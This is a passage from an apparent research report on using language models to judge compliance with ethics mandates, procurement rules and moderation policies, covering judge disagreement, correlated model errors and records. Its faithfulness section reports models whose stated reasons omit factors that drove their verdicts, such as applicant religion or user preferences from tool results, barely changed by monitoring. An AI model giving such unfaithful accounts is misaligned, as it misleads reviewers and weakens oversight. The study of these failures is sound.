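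Across 65 close requests under nine policies, changing the decisions recorded on past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. Perhaps the request looked weaker beside cases that clearly met the rules. The drop was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved, so it wasn't just a correction of over-generous verdicts.

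An ethics council would want a model to follow precedent to some extent, so the effect of the labels is not a fault in itself. But the model could also follow a past decision that was recorded wrongly or that depended on a fact missing from the new case. The labels' effect fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

Yao and colleagues also had a model decide the past cases again before showing them. When a random quarter of the labels were wrong, this check reduced their measure of the resulting shift by an estimated 31% to 50%. They had aimed for 70%, and fell short partly because the checking model also made errors. An institution with a few hundred precedents would probably do better to have people check them.

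### BMMS: one set of answers, three judges

Changing the model can affect compliance scores more than changing the prompt. Rhodes and Singer (2026) measured this effect in *BMMS*, the Behavioral Misalignment Metric Suite, which tests whether AI systems follow any set of written rules that a user supplies. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles for their models, financial conduct rules and laws on AI transparency. The scores use only 397 of these obligations because many applied to firms and not to an AI assistant's answers.

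Each system faced four tests per rule, from a direct request to one that pressed it to break the rule. A judge model gave each answer a violation value of 0 for compliant, 0.5 for marginal or 1 for a violation, and left out answers that didn't engage with the test. The score is:

score = 1 − (sum of weight × average violation value) / (sum of weights)

Both sums run over the rules. A rule with words like "must" has a weight of 5, and one with words like "should" has a weight of 1.5. Suppose a mandate has one "must" rule and two "should" rules. A system that violates the "must" rule in half its tests and follows the others scores 1 − (5 × 0.5) / 8, or 0.69. If it instead violated one of the "should" rules half the time, it would score 0.91.

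Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge. Rhodes and Singer then had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 judge samples of the same stored answers, so any change in the scores came from the judge. On average, Gemini's scores were 0.037 higher than Claude's and GPT-5.4's were 0.098 lower. The score of one system, Gemma 2 9B, varied by 0.216 across the three judges, about two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest main scores of all the systems (0.88 and 0.55).

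Gemini and GPT-5.4 ranked the seven systems in the same order. Claude's ranking differed only in swapping two systems whose scores were 0.02 apart.

Anyone who reports a single compliance figure should name the judge and give the range of scores from other judges. A bank that requires a score of 0.70 could accept or reject a system on the same answers, depending on the judge. Even a simple count of violations can vary a lot between judges. On a sample of 40 tests of OpenAI's strictest rules, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35% with Claude as the judge, 22.5% with Gemini and 42.5% with GPT-5.4.

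The stable ranking is more reassuring for a buyer choosing between systems than for a fund, which has to decide whether each company is in breach. With a stricter judge, the fund would exclude more companies even if their ranking stayed the same. Judges also don't always produce the same ranking. In Ayyagari's study, the Gemini judge and the two Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of chatbot pairs in opposite orders on one benchmark. Models' judgments may also differ because the models rely on different parts of the policy, as Majumdar and colleagues found with the Bluesky posts.

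The BMMS scores may also be too harsh. The extraction step sometimes dropped a rule's qualifying clause, so a system that correctly applied an exception could be marked as violating the rule.

### AIReg-Bench: models against legal experts

Comparing model judges with each other shows how much they differ, but finding which is closest to an expert requires expert scores. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. A language model wrote the excerpts, some with deliberate violations of the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts, from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers, scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared the models with the median of the three scores.

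Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With this weighting, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts one sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5, so the figures aren't comparable with kappas for yes-or-no verdicts. Gemini was within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts.

Some models found compliance too readily, so an institution that screened with one of them would miss breaches. o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. GPT-4o was also too lenient, and telling it to be harsh and critical reduced this bias but made it agree less with the experts. GPT-5 had almost no bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly stricter than the experts.

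The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, of 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from one expert who was usually strict and another who was usually lenient. Without those two, alpha rose to 0.786. The experts' moderate agreement does not show that Gemini was more reliable than they were, because the median of three scores is steadier than any one person's score.

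The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, because each excerpt covered a single article of the law and the model had all the relevant text.

### Why copies of a model are not a committee

A model can have a flip rate of zero and still be badly wrong, like the vendor's program that marked supermarkets as tobacco producers. Human committees disagree much more, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, but their disagreement can expose mistakes. If one of five members misreads a clause, another can object, and the error may affect only the cases prepared by the member who made it.

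If a model misreads the tobacco clause, five copies of it will all make the same mistake. Combining their votes can smooth out random variation between runs, but it doesn't add an independent view. Even retraining the model adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

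### Whether panels of different models help

An institution could instead combine models from several companies. How much this adds depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If n models have errors with an average correlation of r, their votes are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With no correlation, nine models are worth nine votes. With a correlation of 1, they are worth one.

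*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

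By the same measure, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people drawn at random from a large crowd would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Members of an ethics council read the same files and discuss them, so their votes are probably less independent.

Stronger models seem to share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested several panels on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The table gives results for RewardBench, a general dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The open models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

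| Panel | Effective votes, general | Majority correct, general | Effective votes, safety | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but on the general dataset they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding small open models to the six commercial ones roughly doubled the number of effective votes on that dataset, because the two groups tend to make different mistakes. It did much less for accuracy, because a more independent vote helps little if it comes from a model that is often wrong. The full panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading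 models on the general dataset and slightly more accurate on the safety one, but with only 300 to 400 comparisons in each, neither difference is conclusive.

A panel of models may be more useful for finding difficult cases than for deciding them. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of those where at least one dissented, so an institution could send the split cases to people. But independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong, whereas these nine models were wrong on 29 of their 319 unanimous answers, and reviewers who saw only the split cases would have missed all of those errors.

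## Procurement rules and decisions that can be appealed

When every model on a panel makes the same mistake, someone outside the panel has to catch it. In public procurement that is often a losing bidder, who knows the market, has money at stake and can appeal the buyer's decision to an independent review body.

### How a public buyer excludes a bidder

Article 57 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive lists the grounds on which a buyer must exclude a bidder and those on which it may. A buyer must exclude a bidder if the bidder or one of its directors has a final conviction for taking part in a criminal organisation, corruption, fraud, terrorist offences, money laundering, or child labour or other human trafficking. It must also exclude a bidder if a final decision has established that the bidder owes taxes or social security contributions.

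The discretionary grounds include insolvency, grave professional misconduct, collusion with other bidders, serious failings in an earlier public contract, and breaches of environmental, social or labour law. National law can make any of these mandatory.

| Question for the buyer | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Is there a final conviction for a listed crime? | Look-up |
| Does a final decision show unpaid taxes? | Look-up |
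| Is the company insolvent? | Look-up |
| Has it committed grave professional misconduct? | Judgment |
| Has it broken labour or environmental law? | Judgment, unless a court has already ruled |
| Did it fail badly in an earlier public contract? | Look-up of the sanction, judgment of how bad the failure was |
| Is the ground too old to count? | Mostly date arithmetic (normally five years from a conviction, three from the event behind a discretionary ground) |
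| Has the company reformed? | Judgment |
| Would exclusion be proportionate? | Judgment |

In forced labour cases, a buyer can look up whether a company has a trafficking conviction, and must exclude the company if it does. Without a conviction, the buyer can still exclude the company for violating the international conventions on forced labour that the directive lists, but it has to weigh the evidence itself, as the Council on Ethics does.

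Even when a ground for exclusion is mandatory, the buyer may have to use judgment, because a convicted company may show that it has reformed, which lawyers call self-cleaning. The company must have paid or promised compensation, cooperated fully with investigators, and changed its staff, organisation or procedures to prevent a repeat. If the buyer finds this sufficient, it must let the company bid. Otherwise, it must give its reasons. A company that a court has barred from public contracts can't use self-cleaning while the bar lasts.

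Suppose a court convicted a road builder of bribery four years ago. The company has since helped the investigators, dismissed the managers involved and compensated the city. A model that searched only court records would exclude the company, which would be wrong if those measures were enough to make it eligible again. To judge whether they were, the model would have to assess the company's own account of its reforms. Chuang and colleagues showed how a company can raise the score a model gives it by rewriting what it says about itself, so a buyer would want proof of the dismissals and payments.

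Proportionality matters most for the discretionary grounds for exclusion. Under the directive's preamble, minor irregularities should lead to exclusion only in exceptional circumstances, though repeated ones can cast doubt on a company's reliability. A model that assessed each incident separately could miss the repetition.

### The revision proposed in 2026

These rules are still in force. The Commission's September proposal would also repeal two related directives, according to Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating the proposal in the last quarter of 2027, according to ANCE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026).

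According to Jones Day, the proposal's automated checks and a new "once-only" principle are meant to reduce paperwork. Automated checks are much better suited to finding convictions and tax debts than to judging misconduct or reform.

The Act would also combine the exclusion rules in sector-specific laws into a single rulebook, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. This should help both people and models apply the rules, because a ground for exclusion is easy to overlook when it is in a separate law.

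Some of the new provisions concern security and origin. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* describes a procedure for excluding a company that is already carrying out a contract on security grounds. Buyers could also restrict bidding to companies from the EU or from countries with relevant trade commitments. Determining a company's origin may take some judgment when its owners, factories and parts are in different countries.

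### Models sit the exam for Poland's appeal chamber

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes between bidders and public buyers. Candidates for membership need a legal qualification and at least five years' experience in procurement and civil law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, November 2025) reports how GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, did on the Chamber's entrance exam. The Public Procurement Office, which supports the Chamber, initiated the research to find out how far models could help the Chamber's members.

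The exam consists of a knowledge test with 50 multiple-choice questions, a written judgment on a set of facts, and an interview, which the researchers left out. They ran the models under the same time limits as the human candidates, after those candidates had finished. The researchers did not see the questions beforehand or correct any answers. Unlike the candidates, the models could search a database of the Chamber's rulings, official summaries and legal commentary.

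The researchers chose this database search because it had worked best on 249 questions from past exams. After the exam, they also tried the 2025 questions without any search and with a simpler search of the statutes:

| Model | Past exams, database | 2025 exam, database (official entry) | 2025 exam, no search | 2025 exam, statutes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 74% | 72% | 84% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 85% | 40% | 64% | 54% |
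| Bielik | 77% | 70% | 64% | 78% |

Claude's official score is low because a limit on query speed left time for only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher with the simpler search than with the database, but that is a difference of only five questions, so it could be chance. The examiners had expected more than 90% and were disappointed. They suspected that a person with all the statutes to hand would get everything right.

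### Formal checks

Before the Chamber considers whether an appeal is justified, it checks formalities such as the deadline and the fee. The researchers had a model extract the relevant facts, then used ordinary code to calculate the deadline and write the formal part of the ruling from fixed sentences. They tested this on 101 real cases.

GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on yes-or-no items, such as whether the buyer had notified the other bidders, and 98.1% of the time on items such as dates and amounts. Karp and colleagues conclude that leading models can do this work if people review the results. That seems fair, but reviewers would have more to do than these averages suggest. Each case had 16 items, and if errors were independent, GPT-4.1 would get all 16 right in only about 76% of cases. The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, and many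 errors wouldn't change the outcome. But GPT-4.1 got the starting date for the deadline wrong in about three of the 101 cases, and a wrong date could make a valid appeal look late.

### The written judgment

A candidate needs 50 points out of 100 on the written judgment and must make no fundamental errors. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and the examiners would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors anyway.

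None of the models got any of the 30 points for using the right legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 cited rulings that had little to do with the case, and confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, so it solved a problem that wasn't in the case. Bielik mostly repeated provisions already quoted in the exam paper and dated its judgment before the appeal.

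Even the examiners thought the texts looked legally valid at first glance. One said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Karp and colleagues worry that less experienced lawyers wouldn't read carefully enough.

The examiners found Claude's decision largely correct and GPT-4.1's flawed, but they gave GPT-4.1 more points because the exam is graded mainly on reasoning. Grading only the verdicts would have reversed the ranking. Giving more weight to reasoning makes sense for a body whose rulings have to persuade the losing side.

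The study's account of the examiners' criticisms is not entirely reliable. In it, the examiners fault Claude for naming one judge instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several judges when the case required one. Both models had the same case, so at least one of these criticisms must be wrong.

### A model as examiner

The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the same three judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

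| Judgment written by | Total, human examiners | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30), human examiners | Legal provisions (of 30), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have given all three a comfortable pass. Its scores spanned only five points, while the examiners' spanned 29, so subtracting a fixed amount from its scores wouldn't have corrected them. The two sets of marks were close on language but far apart on law and logic. GPT-4o seems to have rewarded texts for looking like judgments.

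This study is small, with one case and one judgment per model. Karp and colleagues don't give the human candidates' scores, so it is unclear how hard the case was for people. Developers have also since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones. GPT-5 made no legal errors in Posner and Saran's accident case, but that task was much narrower than drafting a judgment. The leniency may also be partly specific to GPT-4o, which was too lenient in Marino and colleagues' test as well. The exam results are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, but the exam itself is a good way to test them, because experts mark the reasons as well as the result.

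### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement contracts. Diella had started as a chatbot that January. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

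The opposition disrupted the session and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Fortune (2025) noted that the opposition didn't explain how it thought the government would use Diella to hide corruption.

More than a year later, the government had not built the system that would let Diella evaluate bids. At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had not objected to them. Diella would collect data about companies from more than 40 public registries, so that bidders would no longer have to gather paperwork and officials could no longer manipulate it. It would also evaluate the bids.

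In November, Rama said that Albania was ready to start building the system and that people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. This sounds more modest than the 2025 promise. Also in November, Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella.

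The start date for AI in procurement is uncertain. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj aims to introduce it by autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*, from October 2026, puts the start within the autumn. The later date is more plausible because Rama was still talking about starting construction in November.

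Critics say too little is public to judge the plan. IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that it was still unclear whether Diella had been trained as an independent system. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, AlgorithmWatch expects the software to help decide which bids win, but notes that the details are not public. The government replies that every step will be traceable and that anyone who objects can have the whole process reviewed manually.

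Prosecutors are also investigating the agency that developed Diella. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. As of August 2026 the investigation was continuing and nobody had been indicted. The contract for Diella itself was not among the suspect tenders. A model can't take a bribe, but a corrupt official could still bias a tender through the instructions, data or thresholds that people choose for it.

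Rama argues that Albanian procurement is already better than its reputation. He cites figures showing that 23.5% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%, and that tenders without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4%. If these figures are right, Albania achieved the improvement without AI evaluating any bids, so they provide little evidence about whether Diella will help.

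### What an appeal adds

For larger contracts, the EU's remedies directive requires buyers to send losing bidders a summary of the reasons for the decision, then wait at least ten days before signing. A bidder can use that time to challenge the decision before a body independent of the buyer. If a model produced the decision, the buyer has to defend it against a bidder who knows the tender and is looking for mistakes.

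Most companies and users subject to an ethics mandate are less able to force this. Companies that Norway's Council investigates for their conduct have lost the right to comment on a draft, and the Oversight Board hears only a tiny share of Meta users' appeals.

Appeals in procurement can also reveal breaches a model misses. A losing bidder can argue that the buyer should have excluded the winner, and Karp and colleagues list failure to reject a non-compliant bid as an example allegation. When a fund's model wrongly clears a company, the company has no reason to complain, and its competitors don't win a contract by exposing the error. The fund therefore has to look for these errors itself, for example by having people investigate a sample of the companies the model cleared.

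Bidders appeal only when a contract is worth the expense and effort. In Poland the fee alone is 7,500 to 20,000 zlotys, depending on the contract. An institution therefore can't treat the share of successful appeals as its error rate. But the rulings are useful as a reference set because they record both sides' arguments and the reasons for the outcome, while an exclusion list has only names.

The right to appeal works only if bidders can use it safely. Albanian prosecutors say suspects used violence and intimidation to make competitors withdraw appeals against the agency's tenders. Tirana Times reports that those appeals could have changed which bids won. Rama has promised a manual review, but this would not protect a bidder who is afraid to ask for one.

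The reviewer has to be independent of the model as well as the buyer. If a buyer's model wrote a fluent decision based on a misreading of the law, a review body that relied on an examiner like GPT-4o would probably uphold the decision.

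## Records, stated reasons and human review

To overturn a bad decision, a reviewer has to find the mistake, and whether they can depends on what records the institution kept. If it kept little besides the model's explanation, the reviewer also needs to know whether the explanation describes what produced the verdict, because explanations often do so only in part.

### What a decision record needs

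Suppose a fund excludes an imaginary clothing company, Marrow Textiles, in March, after a model reports forced labour at one of the company's suppliers and an analyst approves the exclusion. In November the company asks the fund to reconsider. Each row of the table shows what happens if one part of the record is missing.

| Missing part | What nobody can reconstruct in November |
|---|---|
| Policy version | The fund reworded its supply-chain clause in June. Nobody can tell whether the March wording covered suppliers. |
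| Model version | The fund's current model clears Marrow. Nobody can tell whether the fund has changed models or the same model has changed its answer. |
| Full prompt | The prompt included three past exclusions as examples. Nobody can see that they may have pushed the model towards excluding Marrow. |
| Sources as they stood that day | A newspaper has since corrected its article. Nobody can tell whether the model misread the original or the newspaper got it wrong. |
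| Model's output | Only the word "exclude" survives. Nobody can see that the model was unsure whether Marrow still used the supplier. |
| Reviewer | Nobody can ask the analyst what they read, or check that they had the authority to approve the exclusion. |
| Reviewer's changes | The analyst deleted a corruption allegation that the model had invented. The model's work now looks better than it was. |

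The fund should also record the model's settings and the number of runs, because the same input can produce different verdicts. Even a full record may not let anyone repeat the decision, because companies eventually retire the models they sell access to. But a person with copies of the mandate and the sources can still judge the case without a model.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) derives ten questions that a record should answer from what its readers need to do: explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes justifies each question by arguing that without an answer, readers could not do at least one of these things.

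Several of the questions cover points that are not in the table. A record should also include why the case was unclear, what the verdict does not establish, the conditions it depends on, and where to object. Marrow's record might state that the exclusion holds only while Marrow keeps buying from the supplier, and that the fund did not find forced labour in Marrow's own factories.

Software can check that a record is complete, but not that it is true. Brandes took an invented record of a decision on which annotators had disagreed and rewrote it to make them look unanimous. The false version passed all four of Brandes's automatic checks. Only a comparison with something outside the record, such as the annotation software's own log, would have exposed it. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. An institution should therefore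 keep at least one log that its reviewers can't edit.

Brandes also wrote a truthful record of a decision that misapplied its own rule. This record passed the checks too, but a careful reader could find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which include social networks, to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Under Article 17(3), the statement must cover:

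- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers
- the facts behind it
- any use of automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can seek redress

Article 17(4) requires the statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law gives no benchmark for this, so platforms decide for themselves how much detail is enough. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means.

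Article 17 doesn't require a platform to disclose the model version or the prompt. A platform could therefore give a user a lawful statement and still be unable to reconstruct the decision a year later.

The EU's AI Act has logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs, normally for at least six months. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

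Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as assessing individuals' creditworthiness, filtering job applications and helping judicial authorities apply the law to facts. It does not list screening companies for a fund, moderating posts or evaluating companies' bids, so the logging rules generally don't cover systems that apply ethics mandates, and most institutions have to decide for themselves what to log. The rules might cover a model that helped Poland's appeal chamber write its rulings, if the chamber counts as a judicial authority.

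### The reasons platforms give

Article 24(5) of the DSA requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database holds billions of statements, which makes it the largest test so far of what a legal duty to give reasons produces.

Most of the reasons are vague. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) estimated that over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. That alone is not a failing, because platforms mostly enforce their own rules. But the form also asks for a category, and one option is a catch-all for other violations of the terms. Ranucci and colleagues note that anything a platform's terms prohibit fits this category, so a platform can always choose it truthfully.

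*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions from around the 2024 European elections. Platforms assigned an average of 42.68% of actions in the database's early period, and 41.04% in the later one, to a broad category that covers everything from nudity to age limits. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. In more than 12,000 statements from a single day, only about 0.1% of its total that day, TikTok reported moderating content before it was published. A simple automatic check would have caught these statements.

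Brandes read 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. The exact numbers are uncertain because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. Brandes also points out that a platform can fill in a required field without answering it. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

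The structured fields have problems too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the same platforms' summary reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. With advertisements excluded, YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, while the database contained about 170,000. X took a median of 31 days to submit a statement. These are simple facts about what a platform did, so getting them right should be much easier than explaining a model's judgment.

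The database leaves out personal data and information about redress, and the statements that users receive may be more informative. But researchers and regulators can't examine those in bulk.

### Why a model's reasons may not explain its verdict

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can be unfaithful. A model explaining a verdict it has already given can write reasons that fit the verdict, regardless of what led to it. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but may still omit a factor that affected the verdict.

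In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model suggest details that might affect a decision, then create pairs of applications that differed in only one such detail. They tested seven models on these pairs. A detail counted as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

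Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs of applications where its decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern when rejecting one application, and said good creditworthiness outweighed them when approving the other. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

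The effects were small, mostly 3 to 5 points in the hiring task, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the method would suit a fund well. The fund could change a company's home country in the file and check whether the verdict changes without the stated reasons mentioning the country.

Models also disclose some influences less often than others. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information that stated or implied the user's political or ethical leanings. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as retrieved emails.

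When their answers followed the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to say in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer if the information came from a tool rather than a message. They were also less likely to say so if they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

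This is a problem for investment screening, where most of what a model reads comes from searches. But Gema and colleagues didn't test slanted news articles, which differ from a user's preference.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to altered questions. When the researchers planted a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the training improved a monitor's score for detecting the hint's influence by 35 points. On more ordinary variations of a question, predictions improved by only 2 points, and the training didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. A trained model may also still follow the hint, but its reasoning discloses the hint's influence, so a reviewer can object to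 it.

Institutions can't get much guidance from model developers on whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), none of the leading developers reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but their methods differ.

### Predicting the next verdict

Even an incomplete explanation may be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five other models saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

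gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that an outsider lacks.

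But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle that it shouldn't actively intervene when the number of deaths is equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A committee that approved the stated principle would have approved a rule the model doesn't consistently follow.

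People may benefit less from a model's explanations than other models do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A reviewer who became more confident without becoming much more accurate might decide not to look further when they should.

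### The reply that committees rationalise too

Human committees may also give reasons other than the ones that led to their decisions. Members can agree on a result first and find arguments for it afterwards, and nobody can inspect their thoughts to check. Courts have long dealt with this problem. Brandes describes how American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later.

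On this view, public reasons are useful because others can test them, whether or not they describe anyone's actual thinking. Readers of the Council on Ethics' published recommendations could check whether a survey supported the Council's conclusion without knowing what had persuaded each member. Outsiders could test a model's reasons in the same way if the institution published them with the sources.

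This reply is convincing for a single decision that someone examines. If the mandate and the evidence justify excluding Marrow, the exclusion is sound even if the model reached it through strange reasoning. The reply is less convincing for thousands of verdicts that nobody will read. For those, the fund depends on the model applying the same reason to the next company, and a good argument for excluding Marrow doesn't show that the model will do so. Committee members can at least be held to a principle they have stated, because colleagues and the public will remember it.

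### Removing a fact or a clause

An institution can test whether a stated reason matters by removing the fact the model cited, running the case again and checking whether the verdict changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses similar tests on legal documents. They measure how a prediction changes when the researchers hide the words an explanation treats as important, and whether those words alone are enough to reproduce the prediction.

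For Marrow, suppose the model cited a campaign group's report on the supplier. The fund could run five versions of the file 20 times each, with these imaginary results:

| Version of the file | Runs that exclude Marrow |
|---|---|
| Complete | 20 |
| Without an unrelated passage of similar length | 20 |
| Without the report | 19 |
| Without the report and a newspaper article about it | 2 |
| With the report as the only evidence | 18 |

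The file contained the allegation twice, so removing only the report would have suggested that the stated reason had no effect. The other versions show that the allegation did matter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, so repeated runs are necessary.

The same method works for clauses, as in Li and colleagues' test of guard models. It would also be useful for checking the rules that models quoted after their verdicts in ModerationBench.

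If a model clears a company because information is missing, such as evidence that the company still uses a supplier, the tester can add that information. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models that answered questions about films and people. When a model said it had ruled out an option because the option's profile lacked a fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

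In a run with three models and four options per question, the stated reason did seem to matter. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the edited option, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The same comparison showed no clear effect with three other models, or with six options. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the option the model had named than on one it hadn't mentioned, so editing a profile can change a verdict even when the edit is irrelevant. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a tester could mistake that effect for evidence that the stated reason was real.

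Rastogi also found that about 32% of the model's specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An institution can catch such errors by checking the explanation against the file before running any tests.

### Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

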